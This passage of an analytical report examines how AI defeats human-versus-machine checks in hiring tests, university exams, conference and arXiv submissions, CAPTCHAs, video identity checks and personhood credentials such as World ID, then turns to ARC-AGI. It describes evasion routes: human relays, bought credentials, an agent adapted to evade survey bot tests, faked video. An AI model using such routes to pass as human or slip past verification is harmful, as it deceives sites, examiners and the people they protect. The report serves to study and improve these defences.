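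Neither kind of audit measures how many current respondents are machines. Litman's team interviewed suspicious respondents by video, and researchers could do the same with a random sample of those whom no detector had flagged. A call would show that an account belongs to a person, but not that the person writes their own answers. To check who writes the answers, researchers could run the typing tests on submissions from workers who have donated their chatbot histories, and find out how often the tests are wrong.

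Websites would also need live audits because, according to Roundtable, outsiders cannot easily replay the data that bot detectors use. hCaptcha could also measure the effect of its puzzles separately from that of its invisible checks. It could show a puzzle to a random half of the visitors it finds suspicious, then compare how many accounts in each half later turn out to be abusive.

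## Case reports: hiring, exams and paper submissions

Employers and universities mainly need to know how much of an applicant's work is the applicant's own. Much of the evidence comes from case reports, in which an institution describes how one of its tests stopped working and what it did next. These reports can establish that a test failed but not how often such tests fail, because institutions whose tests still work have little reason to write about them, and some institutions haven't noticed that their tests have stopped working.

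### A take-home test for engineers

In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes the take-home test he wrote for engineers applying to make Anthropic's models run faster on AI chips. The company has used several versions of the test since early 2024. Applicants received a slow program and a simulator of an imaginary chip, and had four hours to make the program finish in as few clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps) as possible. Anthropic normally asks applicants to do take-home tests without AI, but it allowed AI on this one. The engineers use AI in their jobs, and Hume expected a long problem to be too hard for a model working alone.

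About 1,000 people took the test in its first year and a half. Hume gives some evidence that it measured something useful. The highest scorer in the first group soon worked around a software fault that was delaying a launch, and several of the team's best engineers came straight from university with little else on their CVs. These are selected successes, though, and he could not see how the people he turned down would have done.

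By May 2025, more than half of applicants would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone's four-hour result. Hume used that model to find where it began to struggle with the problem, and started the second version of the task there. He also cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because applicants had trouble setting aside four hours.

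The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped on the mistaken assumption that the chip's memory ruled out any further gain. Most people stop there too. When Hume gave the model an achievable cycle count, it found the trick it had missed, and after two hours it had matched the best human result. The person who achieved that result had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. The hint gave Opus 4.5 an advantage in this comparison, but Hume reports that it also beat people's two-hour results in Anthropic's internal testing system.

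He then tried a different problem, about rearranging data in a chip's memory. Claude Opus 4.5 found a shortcut that he had not thought of. He changed the problem to block the shortcut, and the model seemed stuck, but it solved that version too when he let it reason for longer. Hume thinks the problem was a bad choice, because engineers have struggled with it on many kinds of chip and the model had probably learned from their work. He wanted something unfamiliar for the next version, so he wrote puzzles in a tiny, deliberately awkward programming language inspired by a series of computer games. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he gave it, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still outperform it. Early scores on the puzzles correlated well with the quality of applicants' past work.

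Because the test allowed AI, any applicant could get the model's score by giving it the work. The test could therefore rank applicants only by how much they improved on that score, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best applicants. A ban on AI would have changed this only for people who obeyed it. People still have an advantage when time is unlimited. When Hume wrote, the fastest human solution to the original problem beat anything Claude had achieved, even after many hours.

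Hume's account covers one team, and his employer sells the models that defeated the test. He doesn't report how many of the 1,000 applicants had a model do the work. He also picked the new puzzles because Claude Opus 4.5 failed them, which is weak evidence that later models would fail too. That model is now well behind Anthropic's best, and Hume wondered how long the test would last.

Questions asked in live interviews were no harder for the models. In 2023 Hume wrote one meant to test problem-solving more than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second. His team still uses the question because its other live questions are no harder for models to solve. A live interview offers protection because the interviewer is watching and can ask the applicant to explain. A video call offers less protection than a meeting in person, since the interviewer cannot see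 the applicant's other screen and has to trust that the face and the identity documents are genuine.

### AI answers among students' exam papers

The evidence on exams is better than case reports, because researchers have secretly submitted AI-written answers for real marking. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. The researchers entered 63 answers by GPT-4 in five online psychology exams, alongside 1,134 from students, who sat the exams at home and had either two and a half or eight hours to submit. The researchers pasted in GPT-4's text without improving it, and the markers did not know about the experiment.

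The markers flagged four of the 63 answers for some kind of misconduct, so 94% went undetected. They mentioned AI in only two of those four cases. On average, the AI answers earned about half a degree class more than the students' answers, or roughly five marks out of 100. The AI answers scored lower than most students' answers on the one final-year exam, but that result comes from three essays.

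Markers today may be more alert to AI use, although nearly all of those at Reading already knew that students might use ChatGPT. Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some of the real students also used AI, so the experiment does not show how GPT-4's marks compare with those of unaided students.

In *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using supervised, closed-book exams. They had ChatGPT answer all 33 questions from eight first-year mathematics papers five times, copied the answers by hand into 40 exam scripts, and mixed these with the students' scripts for marking. ChatGPT averaged 71.1 out of 100 and the 128 students averaged 69.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

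ChatGPT did worst in integration, scoring 53.8 against the students' 66.8, because it relied on results that students usually meet in their third year. This was in effect an accidental test for machines, which ChatGPT failed by knowing more than a first-year student should. Giving it the lecture notes could probably have prevented this. The team had disguised the scripts to get fair marks, so the experiment did not test whether markers could recognise them.

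Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that markers would struggle to recognise AI answers. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), all but one of the graders said they could not tell the AI answers from students' work, even after learning which ones they were. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that human markers gave physics essays by AI and by students almost the same average mark (66.4 and 66.2), but AI markers gave the AI essays lower marks than the students'. Software may therefore detect something in the text that people miss, as it did with the transcripts of Turing tests.

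Using AI detectors to accuse students is riskier than using them to study transcripts. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by people writing English as a foreign language, but hardly any by American schoolchildren. A 2026 comparison of four detectors found that false alarms had become rare, but the researchers still advised against using a detector as the only evidence when the consequences are serious.

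### A class whose marks collapsed

Topaz and Bahl examine a dispute at Brown University. In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economics professor, let his students take a mid-term exam at home for the first time, trusting them not to consult anything. The 86 students averaged 96 out of 100. Earlier classes had averaged 65 to 80 on what Serrano says were easier exams. Many students proved one result by the same roundabout argument, which ChatGPT also produced when he gave it the question. He announced that the final exam would be supervised, and 27 students dropped the course or skipped the final. The other 59 had averaged 95.7 on the mid-term but averaged 48.8 on the final. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the mid-term.

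Other people proposed innocent explanations. Students at home have more time and feel less anxious, the final may have been harder, and the class had grown from the usual 30 or so after students heard the exam would be at home. In an earlier comparison of two online courses, marks were 10 to 20 points lower when students were monitored by webcam. That is well below 47 points, but several such effects might add up.

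Topaz and Bahl looked at individual students instead of the average. If the final had simply been 40 points harder for everyone, a student who got 95 on the mid-term would have got about 55 and one who got 85 about 45, so the better student would usually still have been ahead. But the two sets of marks were almost unrelated. Their correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, whereas the innocent explanations predicted 0.4 to 0.7. A study of about 2,000 students from before chatbots were widespread found a correlation of 0.59 between unsupervised and supervised marks. Topaz and Bahl also simulated thousands of classes in which the innocent explanations were true, with marks capped at 100. The simulated classes began to resemble the real one only if luck on the day accounted for most of each student's mark.

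The mid-term marks were therefore almost no use for predicting how a student would do under supervision. That could be because the answers were not the students' own work, or because the final covered largely different material. The marks alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, whether any particular student cheated, or whether Serrano's count of 50 is correct. A student who honestly earned 98 at home and then panicked in the exam hall could have the same marks as one who cheated.

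Surveys are a better guide to how common cheating is, though they depend on students answering honestly. *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports Cornell University research in which 9% of more than 95,000 students at 20 American public universities said they had used AI to cheat. Topaz and Bahl cite a review of older surveys in which 54.7% of students admitted to cheating in online exams during the pandemic, mostly before chatbots were widely available. The surveys used different questions and covered different students, so the lower recent figure does not show that cheating has declined.

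### Papers their authors may not understand

Conferences and preprint servers, which publish papers before peer review, generally allow authors to use AI. But a correct and even important paper no longer shows that its author understands the subject. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without knowing the field or why the problems matter. Such an author could not answer questions after a talk, and talks are a large part of what a conference is for.

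For its 2027 meeting, STOC limited each author to five submissions, ended anonymous submission and made all the papers public. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Authors and reviewers can use AI if they disclose it.

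The two previous meetings each received about 800 submissions. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. The rules may still have kept the number down despite this doubling, since submissions also rose by 50% and 66% at two other theory conferences. But a limit of five affects only people with more than five papers to submit, so it can't prevent a rise caused by many newcomers submitting one each.

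The video comes closer to testing what STOC cares about, but nobody can interrupt a recording, so someone could read out an explanation that a model wrote. The instructions allow authors to prepare slides and organise the talk with AI, though they expect the talk to reflect the authors' own understanding. Checking 1,665 videos of 20 to 30 minutes each would also take between 555 and 833 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members, and reviewers do not have to watch them. STOC calls its rules experiments, and authors will not hear its decisions until February 2027.

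The preprint server arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computing post their papers, limits the number of submissions more strictly. Since 1 October 2026, each person can submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. The effort of writing each paper had limited submissions much as a CAPTCHA does, until AI reduced that effort. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 papers, about twice as many as two years earlier, and its staff and moderators had to deal with almost 9,000 support requests.

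In October, the first month of the cap, total submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with an average of about 3% a month over the previous two years. One month of data is too little to tell whether the cap slowed the growth.

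The total may also be the wrong measure. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors send large numbers of poor papers and take up much of the moderators' time. If the cap stops those authors, it will have worked even if the total keeps rising. But the cap counts only the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting.

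### What the remedies cost honest applicants

Hume's first test resembled the job, but the harder puzzles that replaced it were chosen partly because they were unlike anything an engineer normally does. This hurts applicants who are good at the job but bad at strange puzzles, and helps those who have played that kind of game. Hume also worried that people might be unable to finish a test in two hours if it was hard enough to defeat the model.

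Universities are returning to supervision, the most direct way to find out what someone can do unaided. Topaz and Bahl report that Princeton scheduled 49 take-home final exams in spring 2026, down from 168 a year earlier. England's university regulator, the Office for Students, issued advice in November 2026 that the press summarised as a return to traditional exams and in-person presentations. Rust (2026) argues in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework. A provost quoted in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) objects that in-person exams are a poor test of students' skills.

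The provost has a point, because students can't do three weeks of research in an exam hall. Supervision is also harder on some honest people. Scarfe and colleagues note that home exams suit students with mental health conditions or responsibilities that make it hard to get to campus, although universities can make other arrangements for them. In hiring, Hume preferred take-home tests because applicants could use their own tools unobserved, and because a 50-minute interview is too short for the work he wanted to see.

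An oral defence lets a student spend weeks on her work but still requires her to show that she understands it. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) describes deans experimenting with this format. An examiner can follow up a weak answer, which isn't possible in a written exam, but can examine only one student at a time. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) finds two problems throughout earlier research on oral exams in computing: examiners' hours grow with the number of students, and examiners need a script to treat everyone alike. In one programme with hundreds of students, stress fell after the first oral exam, but someone who takes only one, such as a job applicant, doesn't get that benefit.

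Software could reduce the expense. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) puts the cost of a 30-minute oral exam with an AI examiner at about $3.40, compared with about $25 per student for two human graders, not counting the work of writing the questions. But students who take such an exam alone at home can have another model listen and suggest answers. The university would still need somebody in the room, which would use up part of the saving.

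STOC's video requirement takes authors' time rather than their money. In *The STOC Video*, the mathematician Huiberts writes that she spent half a week making a video of an earlier STOC paper. That video was animated and meant for the public, and the new rules don't require that much polish. Even so, an honest author with five papers may have to prepare several talks that no reviewer watches.

Limits on the number of submissions hardly affect most people, but they are unfair to those they do affect. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's cap, points out that rejected papers count towards it, and that someone who runs experiments with AI and automated equipment may honestly produce results faster than two papers a month. Limits can be stricter for beginners. For 2027, the machine learning conference ICLR allows established authors up to 20 papers, but people who have never published at a major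 conference in the field only one. Rules can also conflict with each other. STOC's *Call for Papers* required authors to post every paper on arXiv before the November deadline, but someone with five papers ready in October could have posted only two of them that month. The organisers later decided to post the papers themselves. However, having no limit also harms honest authors. Dietterich says that the large number of poor papers can delay good ones by days or weeks.

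Allowing AI and raising the standard spares honest applicants from competing with people who use it secretly. Some of Hume's colleagues suggested requiring applicants to do substantially better than Claude did alone. Hume rejected the idea because people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem. By then the model is far ahead, so an applicant's best strategy might be to watch it work. Applicants who can pay for a stronger model would also have an advantage, unless the employer gave everyone the same one.

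Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at Berkeley, has instead removed the reward for cheating on homework. Greenwood reports that Borcherds gives credit for handing it in on time, whether or not the answers are right, because marking for correctness "penalizes students for honesty". He admits this is not a very good system. Honest students get no credit for correct answers, and he needs another test to find out what they have learned.

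## Which differences between people and models last

The tests that sites, survey companies and universities use rely on six differences between people and models: perception and movement, cost, time, persistence, bodily presence and legal identity. A difference is of little use in a test if developers can train it away within a year, or if a relay can defeat it by having a real person supply what the machine lacks.

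### Perception and movement

A picture puzzle works if people see or handle something better than software does. Such gaps still exist. People outscored the best model by 20 percentage points on the spatial puzzles in *TuringSpace*, and by a much wider margin on images hidden in moving dots.

In *COGNITION*, Wang and colleagues attribute some of these gaps to structural limits in the models. The models they tested, all from 2025, easily recognised animals and other objects but often failed to turn a correct description into exact coordinates, keep track of which object was where, or count things in a cluttered picture. The researchers used these weaknesses to redesign a puzzle about picking out an animal, and the leading models' pass rate fell from over 95% to 0%.

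The redesign shows that a site can stop the models available at the time by changing an existing puzzle. But exact clicking has not proved to be a lasting obstacle, since misplaced clicks caused none of the failures that Ding and colleagues examined in the three strongest models. Counting objects in cluttered images may remain difficult for longer, at least until developers train models on such puzzles.

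A relay gets past all these puzzles for a fraction of a cent because the hired worker has human vision. Blind people cannot solve them, and puzzles that require precise dragging also shut out people who cannot use a mouse.

### Cost

A model may pass a test but cost too much to use on a large scale. Wang and colleagues put GPT-5's cost at less than ten cents per pass on the puzzles that were easy for it. Half a minute of a person's time costs about 14 cents at $16.50 an hour, the rate in Jones and Bergen's experiment, so the model is cheaper than a person paid that wage. But services that employ people to solve the puzzles charge 0.1 to 0.4 cents each, so at ten cents the model would be 25 to 100 times as expensive.

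Longer tasks favour the model on cost. At the same hourly rate, the survey that took people 8.2 minutes in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would cost about $2.25 in labour. The agents that Rilla and colleagues tested on another survey cost no more than $1.81 per survey, and most cost far less. Only one agent clearly cost more than a person, at $6.23, and a designer had adapted it to evade Zhang and colleagues' tests.

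The trend also favours models. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) noted in *Personhood credentials* that relatively cheap models of that year outperformed the leading models of 2022, while the price of hiring people to solve puzzles has held steady. As a hypothetical, the cost of a ten-cent pass would fall below 0.4 cents in just under five years if it halved every year, or in about 17 months if it fell tenfold every year.

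A site can try to deter abuse by charging for a subscription or checking for a valid credit card. Adler and colleagues object that fees burden poorer users most and do not deter the most profitable abuse, and that attackers can get around card checks with virtual cards.

### Time

A short deadline stops a slow model, as it did when Mythos 5's puzzles kept expiring, but it will stop fewer models as models get faster. A site could also suspect visitors who answer faster than a person can. This can reveal a machine, but software can wait, as Jones and Bergen's program did before sending each reply, so a slow answer is no evidence that the visitor is a person.

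*ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses speed to admit agents and keep people out. It is intended for services meant only for software, such as a marketplace where agents hire other agents. Earlier tests of this kind set tasks such as decoding a string of characters, which a ten-line script can do without any understanding. In each of ACAPTCHA's three rounds, the visitor receives a technical story averaging about 500 words and has 15 seconds to submit a short answer, such as the name of a compound or a batch code. The later stories refer back to the earlier ones.

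The team ran 20 sessions with Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6. The agent took a median of 7.1 seconds per round, and in 18 sessions all its answers arrived in time, whether or not they were correct. Some sessions ended early because of a wrong answer, so the team recorded 47 rounds instead of 60. If every session included at least one round, the agent completed at most 13 of the 20.

No people took the test. Xu and colleagues calculated a minimum human time from published averages for reading, reacting and typing:

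time in seconds = story length / 5 + 0.35 + answer length / 0.9

For an average story of 682 tokens and a ten-token answer, the formula predicts about 148 seconds. This is not a true minimum, because some people read faster than average and anyone can skim. But the conclusion probably still holds, because the formula predicts 82 seconds for even the shortest story, at 352 tokens, and a person would have to work more than five times as fast as that.

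A person can still get in by having an agent take the test and then using the account herself, which is a relay in reverse. Xu and colleagues concede that the test cannot exclude someone whose tools meet the time limit. The test also excludes honest agents that run on slow models, just as deadlines on ordinary sites exclude people who read slowly or use a screen reader.

### Persistence

A model can retry without getting tired, and an attacker can run as many copies as the budget allows. Tests can look for this persistence. Adler and colleagues suggest that a dating site might notice an account that is active at all hours, which could mean its owner has handed the conversations to an agent. Limits on retries, or on how many papers a person can submit each month, also counter persistence, as long as the visitor cannot come back under another name.

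Nobody can quickly produce five years of ordinary account use, and in *Broken Gates* a long-used account made the difference between failing and passing reCAPTCHA v3. But an attacker can start building a history early. Adler and colleagues warn that agents may be more patient than people and better at running many slow frauds at once. For example, an attacker might create dozens of fake volunteer programmers who spend months earning the trust of a project that maintains widely used software. This scenario was speculative when they wrote.

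An attacker without time to build up a history can buy or borrow an account that already has one, as people do with MTurk worker accounts. People who have just bought their first phone, or who delete their cookies, have no history to show.

### Body and presence

Having a human body is so far the hardest difference for software to remove. In-person checks rely on it, since nobody has built a machine that can walk into a bank and pass for a customer. A check by camera is much weaker because the bank receives only data, which software can produce. Adler and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI tools could already create a realistic selfie of someone holding a matching driving licence. They also cited incidents in which fraudsters impersonated executives and politicians on video calls. These incidents show that faked video can work, but they don't establish how often it does.

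Newer products no longer rely only on the face shown on a call. In April 2026, World, a company that sells proof that users are human, announced a check for Zoom meetings that compares three images: a photograph taken when the participant enrolled in person, a live selfie from the participant's phone, and the video frame that others in the meeting see. An impostor would have to produce a convincing fake of an enrolled person and also pass the selfie check. The company claims high assurance, but its announcement includes no error rates.

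The check doesn't test sound, so a voice in the meeting could be fake. In the experiment by Li, Gao and colleagues, listeners took speech systems for human at most 31% of the time, which suggests that people can still recognize machines by their voices. But those systems held conversations by themselves. A fraudster using voice-changing software supplies the rhythm and emotion himself, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether listeners would detect him.

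Colleagues could also check that a caller thinks like the person they know. Models imitate people in general better than they imitate a specific person. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies of "digital twins", which are models given more than 500 of a person's survey answers. The twins' answers to other questions correlated at only 0.20 with the person's own. But those studies measured opinions and choices, and an impersonator may not need to reproduce either to be convincing on a video call.

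A relay can defeat even an in-person check. Xu and colleagues mention RentAHuman, a site where agents hire people for physical tasks. An agent could send someone to collect a parcel or open an account, and the staff would not know who had sent her. An exam hall is harder to defeat because the candidate has to stay in the room until the work is finished. In-person checks also exclude people who live far away, cannot leave home or cannot afford the journey.

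### Legal identity and accountability

Asking for a legal identity means that someone can be held responsible for how an account is used. A railway that knows who owns an account can refuse to sell to her or take her to court, whether she or her AI agent bought the tickets. But an examiner can't use the same check to find out who wrote an essay.

Fraudsters can use someone else's identity as well as someone else's account. Adler and colleagues note that attackers buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. American businesses can pay to check a driving licence against official records, but that service does not compare the customer's face with the photograph on file. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, and others cannot safely use theirs, such as people who criticise the government that issued it.

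The check also collects more information than most sites need. A forum trying to stop one person from opening 1,000 accounts doesn't need to know its members' names.

### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital token that shows its holder is a real person, ideally without showing which one. Adler and colleagues describe two stages, enrolment and use.

Suppose a tax office issues the credentials. A woman enrols by showing her passport, which she could only have obtained by dealing with officials in person. The office checks that it has not already given her a credential, then sends one to her phone. The credential expires after a while, or she has to prove again that it is hers, so a stolen or sold one eventually stops working.

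When she joins a forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential, which reveals nothing else, not even which credential it is. The phone also sends a pseudonym for that forum, typically calculated from a secret in the credential and the forum's name, so it is the same whenever she returns but different on every other site. The forum can refuse her a second account, or ban her, without knowing who she is. Even if the forum, a dating site and the tax office share their records, the dating site cannot match its pseudonym for her with the forum's, and the tax office cannot see where she uses the credential.

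Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but Adler and colleagues want there to be several issuers, so that no single issuer controls access to the internet. If there are five issuers and the forum allows one account per credential, each person can open five accounts. Someone who wants 1,000 fake accounts then needs the credentials of at least 200 people.

Adler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI could not pass for a person offline or break the best cryptography, and the design depends on both limits. The second is now less certain. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any credential system is at risk. They also said the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand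 quantum computers, are unaffected. Issuers have a strong reason to adopt those standards, because a program that could forge an issuer's signature could create any number of credentials without enrolling anyone.

A credential is also only as reliable as the check made at enrolment. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of designing such systems for their users, describes a blockchain called Idena that uses a Turing test to check that its members are human. Given the results with GPT-4.5, such a test offers little assurance.

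### World ID: uptake and failures

The best-documented attempt to do this on a large scale is World ID, originally called Worldcoin. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded it. People enrol by having a spherical device called an Orb scan their irises. Adler and Hitzig both listed OpenAI as an affiliation, but they do not favour any particular system in their paper.

World Foundation (2026), the non-profit behind the system, reported in July 2026 that more than 39 million people had joined and that Orbs had verified more than 18 million of them. The difference matters because only an Orb scan shows that a member is a unique person. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* found a similar gap in April 2025, with 26.1 million IDs and 12.35 million verified people.

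Growth has slowed sharply. The total passed 10 million in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. Eightco (2025), an investor in the project's tokens, announced 16.9 million that September, an increase of over 800,000 a month. If "more than 18 million" means less than 19 million, the next ten months added at most about 210,000 a month. All these figures come from the project or its backers.

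People do not seem to use the credential much either. World counted more than 450 million uses by April 2026, and World Foundation counted more than 475 million by July. If these round numbers are roughly right, each verified person used it once or twice on average in those three months. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes the April launch, which included a separate app for signing in to other services, as an attempt to reach a wider public. By October the app was available in more than 150 countries, but proving that you are human still required a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Tinder offers the credential as an optional badge. A site that required it would turn away nearly everyone, because only 18 million of the world's eight billion people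 are verified.

The first serious failure was a relay, in which real people had their eyes scanned by the Orb but others then controlled their IDs. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) reported that buyers in China could get credentials for as little as $30. According to Gizmodo, the company said that sellers were passing on verified IDs, not scans of their eyes. The project also pays people in its own cryptocurrency to enrol, which gives them a reason to cheat. Morse's *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto* describes a group in Berlin that reportedly did so.

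Even a credential that people can buy may be better than a puzzle. If each credential costs $30 and allows one account per site, 1,000 fake accounts on a forum would cost $30,000. Solver services that employ people would charge at most $4 to pass 1,000 puzzles. But a buyer can use the same credential on many sites, and on 100 sites the price falls to 30 cents per account. Prices may have changed since 2023.

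Requiring a fresh selfie at each use, as in the Zoom check, makes a credential harder to lend because its owner has to be present. But the owner can still take the selfie and then hand over the account. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to do this wherever a site lets one credential open many accounts.

### Privacy, exclusion and power

The privacy objection begins with enrolment, because people can't change their irises the way they can change a stolen password. OECD's *Worldcoin’s AI Iris-Scan Crypto Faces Global Bans Over Privacy Breaches* (2025) reports that several countries had banned or were investigating the system over alleged misuse of biometric data. Kenya had already suspended it in 2023, when critics quoted by The Conversation said the project was in effect bribing people to hand over such data. World Foundation replies that it processes the data by multi-party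 computation, in which several computers each hold a fragment and none has all of it. An issuer could also base credentials on passports or tax numbers instead of biometrics.

Using a credential is more private than showing a passport, but the protection covers only the credential. Adler and colleagues point out that a site can still recognise a visitor's browser, and that a dishonest site could trick users into uploading identity documents by claiming that their credential needs renewing. Their main reply is that sites with no private way to limit fake accounts may demand legal identity from everyone. The paper cites a proposal in China for a national system that would do so.

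Credentials based on government documents would exclude the 850 million people who have none, and refugees may struggle to get or keep one. As a remedy, Adler and colleagues propose having several kinds of issuer and requiring a credential only for extra features. They add that some of the 3.3 billion people who currently have no official digital identity for online transactions might find a personhood credential easier to get. But an optional credential can still put pressure on people. Once most members of a forum have a badge, readers may dismiss anyone without one as a bot, including a dissident whose government has blocked access to credentials.

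The objection about power is the hardest to answer. An issuer could secretly create credentials for its own use or decide which sites may accept them, and a large site could permanently exclude someone who broke a rule by accident. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits, published code and competition between issuers. Audits help only if someone can force an issuer to accept them, and every additional issuer lets each person open more accounts. Trust in an issuer can also change after millions of people have enrolled. In June 2026 Biometric Update reported that Tools for Humanity, the company that builds World's technology, had hired two law firms to investigate bribery and financial misconduct.

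### Judging conduct and identifying agents

A site could also stop checking whether a visitor is a person. A railway, for example, could limit each account to six tickets a day and cancel any that are offered for resale, whether a person or a program bought them. If the buyer is an AI agent, the railway could ask who is responsible for it.

That requires an identity that others cannot fake. Xu and colleagues describe Web Bot Auth, a draft protocol in which an agent's operator adds a cryptographic signature to each page request. The site checks the signature and can block operators whose agents misbehave. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on this so that a merchant can link a registered agent to its customer and control the payment. Google's reCAPTCHA recognises agents using such signatures and the information the visitor's software sends about itself. It then estimates their intent, for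 example to tell a personal assistant from a fleet of ticket-touting bots.

A signature shows who vouches for a request but not what produced it. As Xu and colleagues observe, a person or a simple script using the same key would look identical to an agent. A shop may not mind, because the operator is answerable either way. The greater weakness is that agents can choose not to sign. Adler and colleagues argue that agents with trustworthy owners will want to identify themselves, so agents that don't will become suspect. That works on a site that already knows it is dealing with an agent. But ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either, so an unsigned agent looks like any other customer, and the site still has to tell people from machines.

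Personhood credentials could fill part of this gap by showing that a real person is behind an agent. World describes a planned product from Okta, a login management company, that would let a site limit the total requests from all of one person's agents. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World has also launched tools for banks that include checks on agents. If an agent causes trouble, the site can suspend its owner's credential, but it cannot tell a victim whom to sue because the credential hides the owner's name.

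Rules about conduct also fail when every act is harmless by itself. Adler and colleagues give the example of a network of fake accounts that only repost what real people have written. They also cite the nearly 18 million comments that bots sent to an American regulator in 2017 about its rules for internet providers. One comment does no damage, but an agency that wants to know what the public thinks has to count people, as does a survey company.

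The table compares the six differences. The durability ratings are judgements based on this evidence, not measurements.

| Difference | Strength of the evidence | Likely durability | Effect of a relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and movement | Strong: several experiments tested people and models on the same puzzles | Short for any puzzle that a program can generate | A hired worker passes for a fraction of a cent |
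| Cost | Fairly strong for short puzzles, mixed for longer tasks | Short: models get cheaper while hired labour does not | Hired labour limits what any puzzle can cost an attacker |
| Time | Weak for deadlines that stop models; moderate for tests that people are too slow to pass | Short for stopping models, long for keeping people out | A person can send an agent, or an agent can use a worker if the deadline allows |
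| Persistence | Moderate: account history clearly matters to one widely used check | Medium: attackers can build up histories in advance | A bought or borrowed account brings its history with it |
| Body and presence | Strong in person; over video, mostly incidents and companies' claims | Long in person, short for video alone | A hired person passes, unless she has to stay and do the work |
| Legal identity | Moderate for holding someone responsible; none for who did the work | Long: it depends on law more than on what models can do | A borrowed identity passes, but its owner risks the penalty |

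## What follows for the design of AI evaluations

Researchers who measure progress in AI often build benchmarks meant to be easy for people and hard for models, as CAPTCHAs are. These benchmarks stop separating people from models for the same reasons CAPTCHAs do. Developers learn what the tasks demand, software produces practice material, and models catch up. The scores are also easy to misread, because they depend on how the researchers ran the models and which people they used for comparison.

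### Three versions of ARC-AGI

AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling each closed shape with the colour of its outline. The player has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two more versions.

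| Version | What the player has to do | People | Best AI at or near launch | Best model in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | 97% and 98% (two testers) | About 20% (2020 contest) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several steps or interacting rules | People solved every task | Single digits | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Discover the rules and goal of a small game by playing it | At least two people in ten finished every game | 0.5% | 100%, or 81.2% in the standard set-up |

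The late-2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except for the 81.2%, which Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The two testers' scores on the first version, from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), are well above what most people would get. Ordinary online participants averaged about 64% on a different set of the first version's tasks in *H-ARC* (LeGris and colleagues, 2024).

The first version lasted about five years. The 2020 contest winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024, the best entry had reached 53.5%. According to the Foundation's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), making language models bigger barely raised their scores. Progress came when models began to reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

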